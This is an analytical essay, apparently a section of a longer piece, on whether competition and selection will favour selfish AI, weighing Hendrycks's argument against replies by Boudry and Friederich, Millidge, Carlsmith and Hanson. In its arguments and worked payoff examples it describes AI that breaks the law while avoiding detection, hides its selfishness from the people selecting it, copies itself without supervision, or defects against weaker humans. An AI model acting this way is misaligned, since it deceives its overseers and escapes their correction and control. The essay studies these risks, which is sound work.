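Whether a strong pull is good depends on what competition rewards. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition between companies and between armed forces will reward selfish AI. "Selfish" here describes behaviour, not motives. Lions that kill their rivals' cubs leave more offspring of their own, whether or not they mean to. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls an AI system selfish if it puts many people out of work, even if it does not know what a human is.

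According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection requires that individuals differ, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three conditions, since companies build many kinds, base new versions on old ones and drop those that fail. Hendrycks expects restraint to put a system at a disadvantage, because a system told not to get caught breaking the law has all the options of a law-abiding one, and more. He therefore expects developers who build altruistic systems to be outcompeted by others who build less altruistic ones. He adds that worldwide coordination could stop this by removing the competition.

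But Lewontin's conditions do not determine which kinds spread faster. In Price's equation, the covariance between a trait and growth can be positive or negative. Suppose that a law-abiding system earns its owner 100 a year and a lawbreaking one earns 105, but the owner loses 400 if the authorities catch it. If they catch 2 per cent of lawbreaking systems a year, these earn 97 on average, and law-abiding systems spread faster. If they catch only 1 per cent, lawbreaking systems earn 101 and spread faster. The two kinds earn the same at 1.25 per cent. Better detection can reverse the direction of selection without weakening competition.

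In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich make a related objection. They argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that AI evolves, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. They note that dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions, but people have bred many of them to be meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. AI development resembles domestication more than blind selection, because engineers make large changes on purpose, borrow ideas from unrelated systems and decide which models to release.

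Domesticated AI need not be safe, according to Boudry and Friederich, since people also breed fighting dogs and armed forces may want lethal AI. Buyers can also get traits they never wanted. Darwin described how people change a breed without intending to, merely by keeping their favourite animals, and called this unconscious selection. Something similar happened in El and Zou's experiments, where simulated audiences rewarded the messages they liked best and, in most cases, got slightly more messages that were false or harmful.

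Another difficulty is that an AI system that understands how people select it could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would have to be selfish already, so hiding it cannot explain where the selfishness comes from. For Hendrycks's mechanism to work, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. This is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, but it does little to reduce the concern about deception. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a system that became selfish for some other reason could still cause a catastrophe.

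They agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral" by copying themselves without human supervision and competing for money and computing power. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their successors instead of leaving the result to blind selection.

### Whether competition favours cooperation

In a talk in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that Alexander's picture of competition that destroys everything of value does not match the living world. Plankton compete fiercely in nearly uniform water, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so competition can maintain a mixture of types. Competition also rewards cooperation, because groups beat individuals. Millidge thinks kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved for this reason, and that societies of AI systems might develop something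 similar.

Millidge lists several conditions for this, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and memory of past dealings. A standard game shows why they matter. Suppose two agents each earn 3 a round when they cooperate. An agent that cheats earns 5 once, after which its partner stops cooperating and both earn 1 a round. If δ is the chance that each round leads to another, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is worth at least as much as cheating if δ is at least one half.

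Suppose one agent is powerful enough to earn 2.9 a round after cooperation ends. It gains from cooperating only if the chance of another round exceeds about 95 per cent, and if it can earn 3 alone, it always does better by cheating. People who had nothing left to offer AI systems would be dealing with agents like this. A commenter on the talk made the same point by saying that humans learned to cooperate with others of similar power, but that their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

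Other commenters doubted that such cooperation would be worth much in itself. They argued that companies keep agreements and protect their reputations, but a world of only companies would be dead. They also argued that an agent that cooperates because it benefits will stop when the benefit ends, whereas a friend would not. Millidge largely accepted these objections and replied that competition can produce goodness but does not always, and that cooperation between AI systems need not include humans.

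### Whether good values can compete

In July 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that discussions of Moloch often treat as one. In an arms race, all sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to reach an agreement if they can check that the others keep it. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about problems of this kind because better technology may make promises easier to verify.

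The problem is harder if good values are themselves a disadvantage in competition. Christiano's "strategy-stealing assumption" is that an agent with good values can acquire resources in the same way as any other agent and use them well later. Carlsmith thinks this may be false, because an agent that refuses to lie, or that has to protect fragile human bodies, cannot copy every strategy. In the extreme case, its rivals want only to grow and consume, like locusts. They might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one slightly sooner, which even an agent that wanted to turn the galaxy into paperclips would consider a waste.

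These problems need different rules because an arms treaty gives every side something it wants, but locusts do not want to slow down. Somebody would have to stop people from creating locusts, or keep the locusts weak. Carlsmith finds that degree of control frightening, since those who hold it could become tyrants or stop the world from learning and changing, but still thinks the best futures probably require some of it.

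Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite worry. Hanson thinks war and business have long selected strongly for societies that work, but that selection on culture is now too weak to remove harmful changes. Norms therefore drift until a civilisation can no longer sustain itself, and groups with many children, such as the Amish, may replace it. Hanson would let capitalism run most things so that competition could again remove norms that do not work, and hopes AI built and owned by capitalists will speed this up.

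Some of the cultural change Hanson describes has a consistent direction, so it is not drift in the sense of accumulated chance. Hanson attributes much recent change to activists, who push in particular directions. Birth rates have fallen in nearly every rich country, rather than rising in some and falling in others, which suggests a shared cause. Hanson could still be right that this trend is harmful and that selection is too weak to stop it, but a rule aimed at its cause might work without more competition.

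The disagreements become easier to assess if one separates what each view assumes about the strength of competition from what it assumes about the target:

| View | Strength it assumes | Target it assumes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Strong enough to override what developers and buyers want | AI that spreads at people's expense | The conditions for selection hold, but the target is uncertain |
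| Boudry and Friederich | Any, while people control copying | Whatever people select for | Domestic animals, and human control over most AI releases |
| Millidge | Strong, between agents of similar power | Cooperation | Many cases in nature, but no reason to expect it to include weaker parties |
| Carlsmith | Strong over a very long time | Growth for its own sake | Arguments about hypothetical agents |
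| Hanson | Weak in culture, strong in business | Societies that last | Broad historical trends, but weak selection among manufacturers |

The manufacturing data are a problem for the arguments of both Hendrycks and Hanson. If more productive firms barely gain market share within a decade, a slightly more ruthless AI system may not take over a market quickly, and capitalism may be a slow way to repair a culture. Selection among AI systems could be much faster, because companies can copy software in minutes and replace it within months. But faster copying would also help a safer system spread more quickly once customers or courts begin to favour it.

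For AI that people still select, the most useful evidence would show what those people reward. Researchers could record which systems companies keep or replace, and check whether the ones kept deceive more or follow rules less closely than others of equal ability. Buyers' preferences would matter much less for AI that copies itself. The line between these two kinds of AI is already less clear than it is for dogs, because Anthropic uses its models to help improve later ones. Developers could report what share of running copies, and of the changes to each new model, a person had approved. If those shares fell, the record of domestic animals would become a poorer guide to AI, and Hendrycks's argument would apply to more AI systems.
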